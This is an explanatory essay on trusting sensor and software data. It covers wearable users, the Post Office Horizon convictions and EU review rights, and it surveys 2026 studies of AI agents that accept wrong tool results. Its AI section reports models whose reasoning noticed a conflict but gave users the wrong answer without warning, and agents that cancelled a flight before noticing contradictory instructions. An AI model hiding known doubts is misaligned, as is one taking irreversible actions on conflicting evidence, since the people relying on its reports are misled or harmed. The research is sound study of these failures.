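People who choose to wear a health device can check it in a different way, by comparing its readings with how they feel. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Wearing Trust*, interviewed 31 people in China aged 61 to 76 who had used health wearables for at least four months. The participants couldn't see the error rates or gaps in the data, so they judged the devices by visible cues such as price and graphs. One chose a device costing over 300 yuan instead of one costing over 70, saying that something so cheap couldn't "really measure accurately". Another suspected that the data from a device showing only a heart rate were made up, and put more trust in a device with graphs, despite being unable to explain them. Fast updates and "AI" labels also made devices seem more capable.

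As the participants used the devices for longer, they relied more on how their bodies felt. One believed a high reading after exercise because they could feel their heart beating fast, but thought similar readings were exaggerated when they felt nothing. Another thought a device was accurate when they were running but sometimes gave strange readings when they were sitting. It is sensible to try to trust the same device differently in different situations, but the researchers didn't test the devices, so nobody knows whether these judgements were correct.

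A feeling is good counter-evidence when it usually accompanies what the device measures and rarely occurs without it. Suppose a watch shows a very fast heartbeat, and the wearer at first thinks the reading has a 50% chance of being right. If people feel their heart pounding in 80% of real episodes and 10% of other moments, feeling it raises the probability to 89%, while not feeling it lowers the probability to 18%.

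High blood pressure is different because it usually causes no symptoms. A smartwatch user of 60 or over who gets no alert still has a 34% chance of having it, as the earlier calculation showed, and feeling well hardly changes that figure. Low oxygen falls between the two. A patient with dark skin who is struggling to breathe has good reason to doubt a reading of 95%, because oximeters tend to read too high on darker skin. Feeling fine is weaker evidence of normal oxygen, because some people with dangerously low oxygen don't feel breathless.

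The comparison also fails if the screen influences the feeling. Suppose a fast-heartbeat alert makes people so anxious that half of them feel their heart pounding when nothing is wrong, while 90% feel it in a real episode. The feeling then raises the probability of a real episode from 50% to only 64%. People can avoid this problem by deciding how they feel before looking at the watch.

One participant took a poor sleep score seriously only when they also felt tired. That may be a reasonable way to decide whether to rest, but it's a bad way to judge the device. If the wearer remembers the days when the score matched how they felt and ignores the others, a watch that gave poor scores at random would gradually seem accurate. Meng and colleagues warn that when sensations are delayed, ambiguous or misleading, agreement with the body can reinforce an error as easily as a correct reading. A diary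 of every score and how tired the wearer felt would at least show the disagreements, although tiredness isn't a direct measure of sleep either.

The man with the ankle tag can tell when his data is wrong more easily than most people who use health monitors, because he knows directly whether he was at home. But he has difficulty proving it to someone else.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

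The British Post Office used accounting software called Horizon to record transactions at its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran many of those branches as independent businesses, were responsible for any money that Horizon showed to be missing. Others judged them by Horizon's records, as they might judge people by a monitoring system's data, although Horizon was not a sensor. The software had not been working properly, but between 1999 and 2015 courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence (*Technology In Disputes*, PLC Magazine, 2025).

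Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English courts could admit a computer-produced statement only if the party using it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have instead presumed that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time.

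The presumption can be rebutted. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on the evidence must then prove that the software worked. In theory, then, a sub-postmaster only had to raise a real doubt about the software.

To raise that doubt, a sub-postmaster needed information she didn't have. She could see that the total was wrong, but not why. The Post Office didn't have to prove that Horizon was reliable until she had evidence of its faults, and her accuser, the Post Office, held the best evidence. It also intentionally failed to disclose evidence, according to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025). PLC Magazine points out that the burden of challenging computer evidence often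 falls on the party that knows least about the technology.

She also couldn't see the pattern across branches from within her own. There were 90 such convictions in the 11 years before 1999, or about 8 a year, and most of them came after Horizon was first used in 1996. From 1999 to 2015 there were more than 50 a year. Such a large rise after a new system arrived was a reason to test the system independently. It didn't prove a fault, because better accounting software might also uncover more theft.

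In 2019 the High Court found in a civil case that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed convictions from the Horizon period as a group. Individual challenges had mostly failed for two decades. Convictions were overturned in large numbers only after sub-postmasters pooled their evidence and obtained documents through litigation.

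The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. It proposed to cover output that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude what a device "merely" captures or records, such as photographs, text messages and breathalyser readouts. This boundary is questionable for sensors because a breathalyser calculates an alcohol level from a physical signal, just as an oximeter calculates an oxygen level and GPS software a position. If courts treated a tag's position as a recording, the reform would not help the man at his front door.

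Restoring section 69 would be simpler, but the ministry points out that courts handle large numbers of cases that use computer evidence, such as driving offences, so proving reliability every time could slow them down. A test of whether a computer was "operating properly" can also miss errors that are part of its design. For example, an oximeter that reads too high on dark skin is working as its maker intended. For a device like this, a court also needs to know how often the output is wrong. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, argued in its response that any reform would also need regular review, so that the law keeps up with new technology, and enough money for measures such as training judges.

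Other respondents also wanted change. Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, called the presumption increasingly unfit. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who has campaigned on the issue for years, proposed a code of practice for judges and lawyers that experts would keep up to date. According to Legal Cheek, the ministry cautioned that no rule of evidence would be enough if a prosecutor deliberately withheld evidence. Duties of disclosure and penalties for breaking them would therefore still matter.

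Progress has been slow. In a December 2024 debate, Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that a minister now answering for the government had backed an amendment that April, while in opposition, to remove the presumption (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Baroness Chakrabarti later proposed bringing back section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, but withdrew it on 11 February 2026 and asked the government to produce a solution at the bill's next stage (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Her reply suggests that the minister was concerned about cases in which computer evidence is the sole or decisive evidence. A rule limited to those cases would have protected many sub-postmasters without requiring proof for every text message.

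Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that another minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". But on 9 September 2026 the Ministry of Justice page still listed the exercise as a closed call for evidence, and the Starmer government that began it had left office. The presumption therefore appears to remain in force.

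### What European Union law provides

EU law takes a different approach and gives some people a right to have a human reconsider an automated decision. The rights come from three laws with different starting dates:

| Provision | What it requires | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22(3) | A chance to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest certain fully automated decisions | Has applied since May 2018 |
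| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI designed so that people can understand, override and stop it | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations using high-risk AI must appoint competent overseers with training and authority | Starts on the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role in certain harmful decisions | Depends on high-risk rules that start on 2 December 2027 |
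| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Human oversight, explanations and review of decisions about platform workers | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 |

The GDPR gives people only a narrow right to contest automated decisions. Article 22 concerns decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 22(3), people can contest such a decision when it is necessary for a contract or rests on their explicit consent. If EU or national law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

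A separate EU directive covers police and other authorities that enforce criminal penalties, so data from an ankle tag would usually fall under it instead of the GDPR. The directive permits fully automated decisions only under a law that provides safeguards, which must include a right to human intervention. Unlike the GDPR, it does not explicitly include a right to contest the decision.

Other GDPR rights may help more people, because they don't depend on whether a decision was fully automated. Article 15 lets people get a copy of their personal data, Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 18 lets them have the use of disputed data restricted while the organisation checks it. These rights are easier to use when the dispute concerns a fact, such as where someone was at 9 pm, than when it concerns a label such as "aggressive", which may have no agreed test of accuracy.

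The AI Act's duties for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, which include some AI for monitoring workers and for detecting cheating in exams, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Its duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover were due to apply a year later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Annex III duties to December 2027 and the product duties to August 2028. A tag that only compares a position with a fixed boundary may not count as AI.

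Article 14 requires suppliers to provide high-risk systems in a way that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since warnings had little effect in the training experiment with the life-support system. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give them the authority to do so. The organisation must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, which could preserve evidence for a dispute.

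Neither article lets the person being monitored demand a review. Article 86 comes closer, but it gives people a right to an explanation, not a correction. It covers most of the uses in Annex III but nothing outside it, so it would generally not help a patient question an AI-based bedside monitor. Its starting date is less clear because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. But since it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, people can't count on it before December 2027.

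The more specific Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders, and applies to decisions that automated systems support as well as ones they make. Suppose an app's GPS data suggest that a rider keeps leaving his route, and the company suspends his account. The directive requires a human to make that decision, and the company must give the rider written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. He can ask for a review and must get a substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the company must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The company must also change the system, or stop using it, to prevent similar decisions.

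The directive also protects the people who oversee these systems from being fired or disciplined for overriding them. It binds governments, which must pass laws to apply it to companies. Until his country does, the rider usually can't enforce these duties against a private company.

### When a human reviewer changes nothing

Requiring a human reviewer does little if the reviewer always agrees with the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses this risk in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Reviewers may feel unqualified to challenge a complicated output, or fear blame if they overrule it and it turns out to be right. Some researchers call the result "quasi-automation", because a person formally makes each decision but the software effectively determines it.

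The European Data Protection Supervisor gives the example of police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using software that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the software. They may have deferred to it, or they may have reached the same conclusions themselves. Comparing their final decisions with ones they made before seeing the software's assessment would help to show which.

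The EDPS's example of school exams gives clearer evidence of powerlessness. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, even if its members spotted errors.

Nominal human review can weaken a person's rights. An organisation that adds someone to approve every output can claim that its decisions are no longer "solely" automated and that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. European data-protection regulators have rejected such token involvement and say that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be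 an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it when deciding whether to deal with someone.

A low rate of reversals doesn't by itself show that review is a formality, because the system may be right. In the opening example, though, 300 of 775 disputed flags were wrong. A reviewer who upheld all of them would decide 61% of the disputes correctly but help no one who had a valid complaint. To test whether its reviewers catch errors, an organisation could give them some disputed records whose true answer it already knows, including wrong ones, and count how many of the wrong ones they reverse. As with any remedy for over-trust, it should also count how often they overturn correct records.

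### What a workable challenge needs

Suppose the man at his front door receives a warning for crossing the boundary. He first needs the raw record, meaning the positions, their times, any estimate of their accuracy and the rule that turned them into a violation. The word "violation" could describe a single position 3 metres outside, as drift would produce, or an hour of positions 500 metres away, which is hard to explain by drift. He also needs the organisation to preserve the data as soon as he objects, before its software deletes or overwrites them.

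The tag's calibration history comes next. If staff tested the tag at a known location last month and have not changed its software since, a fault is less likely. If other wearers of the same model began reporting false crossings after an update, his complaint becomes much more credible. Individual sub-postmasters couldn't see this kind of pattern. So an organisation should compare complaints and tell people about known faults without waiting for them to guess what to ask for.

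Error rates need to fit his circumstances. An average from open fields may mislead if he lives between tall buildings that block or reflect satellite signals. Suppose the system records a brief false crossing on one night in 20 for each person at home on such a street. With 1,000 people in similar streets, it would record about 50 false crossings a night. The reviewer would have to compare that figure with how often people really step outside for a minute, because false and real crossings can't be told apart from the record alone.

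If the tag can't establish where he was, independent evidence might, such as a neighbour who was with him, a timestamped photograph or a short-range radio beacon in his home. A location history from his phone is less useful, because the same buildings may have disturbed its GPS. Meng and colleagues suggest telling wearers in advance what kinds of evidence count, because some evidence, such as a photograph, has to be collected at the time. But a man who was alone at home may have no such evidence, and a fair procedure shouldn't treat that as proof that he went out.

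The reviewer should be someone other than the person who issued the warning, with time to examine the evidence and the power to cancel the penalty. The rules should also make clear who must prove what. The organisation chose the tag, holds its records and can test it, so it can usually show that the tag was reliable much more easily than the wearer can show that it wasn't. A possible return to prison justifies a full technical investigation, but investigating every small deduction of points that thoroughly would be excessive. Where waiting is safe, the organisation should suspend the penalty until the review is over.

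If he wins, the correction has to reach everyone who received the original report. Article 19 of the GDPR requires organisations to pass corrections on to each recipient unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Sending a correction isn't always enough, because recipients also have to see it and stop acting on the earlier version. The police at Kenwood High School acted on a gun alert that reviewers had already cancelled. Software may also have used the false crossing to calculate a risk score. If so, someone has to recalculate it, or the man will still face closer supervision because of a night he spent at home.

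## Do AI models question the sensors and tools they read?

Developers increasingly use large language models to interpret sensor data for people. A model might summarise a patient's overnight data for a nurse, or answer a question about the readings on a watch. If it treats a wrong reading as correct, it may pass on the error in fluent prose with no sign of a problem.

A language model works with text. Software gives it an oxygen reading by writing something like "oxygen saturation: 94%" into its input. The model breaks this into short pieces called tokens and generates a reply from them. An AI agent also writes requests to tools, such as a search engine or a hospital database, and receives each result as more text.

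When a request fails, the text the model receives usually contains an explicit message such as "timeout error". But if a finger clip has slipped, the text may still be "oxygen saturation: 94%" when the true saturation is 88%. The model doesn't see the ragged pulse trace that might have made a nurse suspicious unless a programmer arranged to include it. Without the trace, the model can detect the error only by comparing the figure with something else, such as earlier readings, another sensor, or general knowledge of what is possible.

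### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how much difference an error message makes. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems for jobs such as booking travel and controlling a vehicle. In most trials, the test software introduced one of four faults. Three of these produced an error message: the software made a tool time out, removed a tool, or rejected a request as if an input had been renamed. The fourth was silent, and the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off.

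A separate language model judged from each agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It agreed with a human on 86% of the trials that both assessed. Of the 1,920 trials, 1,694 were usable. Agents treated explicit errors as problems 91.3% of the time and plausible but wrong values 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly.

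The last figure makes the agents' doubts less informative. If 10 of 1,000 tool results were wrong without any error message, an agent would, at these rates, question about 6 of them and about 265 of the 990 correct results. Only about 2% of the results it questioned would be wrong, compared with 0.6% of those it accepted.

Agents detected the three explicit errors at almost the same rate, although each error required a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of the result. Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did no better than ordinary models from the same families. They treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in how often they recovered. However, the comparison covered only three pairs of models,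 and one pair accounted for much of the difference.

Silent failures hardly changed what the agents did to the simulated systems. Trials with a silent failure ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs. The agent can still report the wrong value to the user, and a test that checks only the system's final state would miss that.

### Right answers replaced by wrong ones

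*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how often wrong tool results reach an agent's final answer. The researchers gave 14 models three tools. The first was a web search whose results they had rewritten to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. The second was another AI model that summarised documents and included a false claim. The third ran the agent's arithmetic, then multiplied every number in the output by a hidden factor.

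| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adopted the wrong result | Adopted it where the model had been right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Accepting a wrong search result can be reasonable. For example, a model whose training data predate an election should usually believe a search that names a new chancellor. The researchers also rewrote later search results to support the same wrong answer, so searching again seemed to confirm it.

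The arithmetic results are harder to excuse. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems unaided, yet adopted the tool's wrong output on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. They could also have tested the tool with a sum they already knew. With a hidden factor of 1.5, for example, it would have returned 6 for 2 + 2.

Six of these models adopted wrong arithmetic 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, but only 1.8% of the time when the same numbers appeared as information from the user. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including whether the model could call a tool, so the source alone may not explain the gap.

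Some models generated reasoning that cast doubt on a result, then gave the user that result anyway. One Qwen reasoning model adopted a wrong arithmetic result in 355 runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of them and contained the correct value in 259, but none of its final answers included a warning. Some of the conflicts may have been only about rounding or formatting. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the search and arithmetic answers that adopted a wrong result included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, the model that produced most of those warnings, the figure was 1.5%.

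### When a tool is worse than no tool

A wrong tool result can leave an agent worse off than having no tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's instructions and available actions the same and changed only what its tools returned: correct evidence, misleading evidence, or no evidence. The scores below run from 0 to 100. The last column uses them to calculate the share of tasks that could have misleading evidence before the agent would do better with no evidence.

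| Model and task | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step questions | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, multi-step questions | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checking claims | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

GPT-4o had a lower break-even share than Qwen on the same kind of question because it gained less from good evidence and lost more to bad evidence. It could already answer more of those questions from what it had learned in training. A tool may have to be more reliable to be worth using with a more capable model.

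The misleading evidence in these tests lasted for the whole task, which is harsher than a brief sensor fault. When Qwen received misleading evidence early but could get correct evidence later, its score on multi-step questions recovered to 39.1. All the models in this comparison are also fairly old.

### When the user contradicts the sensor

Models can also make the opposite mistake and disregard a correct sensor. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, wrote 252 cases in which correct sensor data supported one answer and the user claimed another. For example, a device's motion data indicated walking while the user claimed to be sitting. Four openly available models had to choose one of four answers in each case.

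| Form of the sensor data | Chose the sensor's answer | Chose the user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained motion statistics, such as "0.2801" | 0–2% | 90–100% |
| Smart-home logs with room names | 8–38% | 63–92% |
| Health readings with labels and a normal value for comparison | 5–55% | 0–15% |

The ranges cover the four models, and the remaining choices matched neither source. The largest model did better than the others on the smart-home logs but no better on the motion statistics.

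To find out why, the researchers measured how adding a piece of information changed each model's internal state. Only part of such a change can affect the choice between the four answers, so they calculated:

integration ratio = size of the part that can affect the choice / size of the whole change

Motion data scored 0.03 to 0.08, compared with about 0.03 for a random change in a typical model. The users' claims scored 0.07 to 0.17. The motion data entered the model but had little influence on its answer.

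Sensors can be wrong, and Zhang, Qin and Chen agree that no source deserves blind trust. But they give two reasons why reasonable doubt about the sensors doesn't explain why the models believed the user. The data were correct in every case, and the models still couldn't make use of them. And if the models had been weighing the sensors' reliability, they should have been just as doubtful about the labelled health readings.

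The first reason is the stronger one. When two of the models received sensor data with no claim from a user, they chose the right answer only 29% to 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so they evidently couldn't read much of the data. That makes "trusting users over sensors" a misleading description, because a person who couldn't interpret the statistics would reasonably believe the user too. An honest reply would have been that the data were unreadable, but the four-answer format didn't allow it. The second reason is weaker because the health cases differed from the motion cases in subject as well as format.

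Zhang, Qin and Chen say that a user's own report is often the best evidence of pain or tiredness, so sensors shouldn't always take priority. They want designers to decide openly which source has priority for each purpose. A model that always favored an ankle tag's data over its wearer's account couldn't help the man wrongly flagged at his front door.

### Conflicting evidence and rare failures

Sometimes an agent should stop and ask because its sources disagree. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models do this, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail. In one example, a file's label dates it to 2024 while the official register lists a 2025 version. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pairs right.

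Conflicting evidence was the hardest of eight categories. On average, models handled both tasks correctly in 28% of these pairs, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, did so in 40%. The average was 56% for critical tool failures, and 16 of the 17 models did better on those than on conflicting evidence. This fits Kraishan's finding that agents handle explicit errors better. Each model attempted only 30 to 39 pairs per category, once each, so the scores of individual models are rough.

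In the three categories where the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent, so more searching would not have prevented them.

Wearable data can conflict in the same way. Suppose a watch's heart-rate log shows a steady 58 beats a minute while its location log shows the wearer covering 5 km of woodland path in 20 minutes. Each log looks normal by itself, but few people could run that fast with such a slow heartbeat, so either one of the logs is wrong or the wearer wasn't running.

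People check a system less when it rarely fails, and models might do the same. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, comes closest to testing this. Three small models repeatedly called a tool that failed at rates from 20% down to 0.01%. When a model had to explain each failure immediately, its explanations averaged 28 words at a failure rate of 5% and 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. But the explanations varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

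The experiment also measured how much the models wrote and how confident they claimed to be, neither of which shows whether they would have investigated. The failures were invalid results, which are easier to spot than plausible wrong values. At the three lowest failure rates, 50 attempts would usually contain no failure, so Mao inserted one after a mostly artificial history of successes. It is therefore still unclear whether models become complacent.

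### Which remedies worked?

Yang and colleagues added three different instructions to the agents' prompts and, as a fair test of any remedy requires, checked performance with correct results as well as wrong ones. The table shows averages for six models:

| Instruction | Search: right when results were correct | Search: adopted wrong results | Arithmetic: right when results were correct | Arithmetic: adopted wrong results |
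|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 90.9% | 67.6% | 100.0% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% | 99.9% | 30.4% |
| Disclose conflicts to the user | 93.3% | 72.0% | 99.9% | 38.6% |

Telling agents to verify conflicts was the best overall choice because it reduced errors without making them reject good results. Telling them to compare search results with what they knew prevented more errors, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were correct. Even if agents answered correctly every time they avoided a wrong result, this second instruction would raise overall accuracy only where more than about 30% of search results were wrong.

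Kraishan found that telling agents to check briefly whether each result was what they expected didn't improve detection of plausible wrong values. The detection rate was 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it. The test used only one pair of Claude models, and the instruction didn't cover what to do when a result conflicted with their expectations. Kraishan also cites an earlier study in which a short warning did help, but the models in that study only had to judge a single result, not continue with a longer task.

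Warning labels had little effect. When Yang and colleagues labelled the wrong search results "Low" reliability and told agents to consider the label, adoption of those results fell only from 75.4% to 70.3%. With a stated reliability of 0.10, adoption was 71.5%. Training models to prefer answers that resisted wrong results reduced adoption by 1 to 5 percentage points.

A simple classifier could tell correct arithmetic results from wrong ones almost perfectly by reading the internal activity of three of the models, so that activity contained some trace of the problem even when the answer didn't change. Adjusting the activity made the models adopt wrong results less often, but strong adjustments also harmed accuracy when the results were correct. Zhang, Qin and Chen similarly adjusted two models to reduce the influence of the user's claim. Accuracy on motion data rose from almost zero to between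 22% and 28%, about what guessing would achieve.

Rejecting a bad result helps only if the agent has something better to use. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that agents asked to search again often went back to their original answer. This works well if the agent already knows the answer, but no model can work out a patient's oxygen level from general knowledge. For sensor data, the better answer usually has to come from another measurement.

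### Do the results apply to the strongest models?

None of these experiments covers the strongest models available in October 2026. The nearest evidence on wrong search results is a smaller test by Yang and colleagues, with 90 questions and one attempt at each. When GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 received a wrong answer from search, they adopted it 49% to 59% of the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they still adopted it 33% to 40% of the time.

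Progress may also be uneven. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted only 8% of wrong arithmetic results but 41% of wrong search results. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models were better than older ones at recognising when to stop, whereas newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at recognising when to stop. The exact error rates probably won't apply to the latest models, but developers can't assume the problem has gone away. The motion-data results are the hardest to apply to leading models, because all four models tested were small enough to run on far less computing power than the leading ones need.

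### What good conduct would look like

The three instructions Yang and colleagues tested are a useful start for a standard of good conduct. For the runner with the slow heartbeat, a model should first name its sources by reporting that the watch's optical sensor recorded 58 beats a minute and its GPS recorded 5 km in 20 minutes. Saying only "You had an easy run" would hide that there were two measurements.

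The model should then test whether the figures are plausible, both individually and together. Neither is strange alone, so both would pass if checked separately. If the model has data from the wearer's earlier runs, it can also compare this heart rate with her usual one at that speed.

Next, the model should look for independent evidence. The watch's motion sensor could show whether she was taking steps, and it could ask her whether she was cycling. Another average from the same heart-rate sensor would add little, for the same reason that the agents couldn't correct a rewritten search by searching again.

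If the conflict remains, the model should say so and explain what would settle it. For example, it could tell a runner, "Your heart-rate reading doesn't fit the speed on your GPS. The sensor may have lost contact, so I haven't used this run to estimate your fitness." If the next step is hard to undo, the model should raise the conflict before acting. Liu and colleagues found that some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

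A model that flagged every small discrepancy would soon cause the same problems as any system with too many false alarms. It should interrupt the user when a discrepancy could change a decision, and log minor ones where the user can see them.

### What a summary leaves out

A model's summary, such as "oxygen stable at 94% overnight", gives a nurse even fewer cues than a bare number in the hospital's record. The nurse can't tell whether the model found a gap in the data, received conflicting readings, or had to request the figure several times. The summary may also leave out a danger that nobody asked about, as happened with the chest scans.

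A test by Yang and colleagues shows how hard it is to challenge a report without seeing its source. Seven models answered questions about long documents, using only a report of eight to ten sentences from another AI model. With correct reports, they were right 99.2% of the time. When the researchers changed one decisive sentence, the models chose the wrong answer it supported 94.7% of the time. The rest of the report would not necessarily have exposed the error, and a person with the same report would have had little more information than the models did.

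The lack of a warning is also weak evidence that a result is correct. The agents rarely warned about the wrong search and arithmetic results they adopted, so even if they never warned about correct ones, seeing no warning would reduce the odds of such an error by only about 4%.

A summary can keep some of the missing cues if it gives the time, source and signal quality of each important reading and notes any conflicts. A link to the original trace would let the nurse check a doubtful figure herself. The software should take these details from the monitor's record, because a model that writes them from memory could get them wrong as well.
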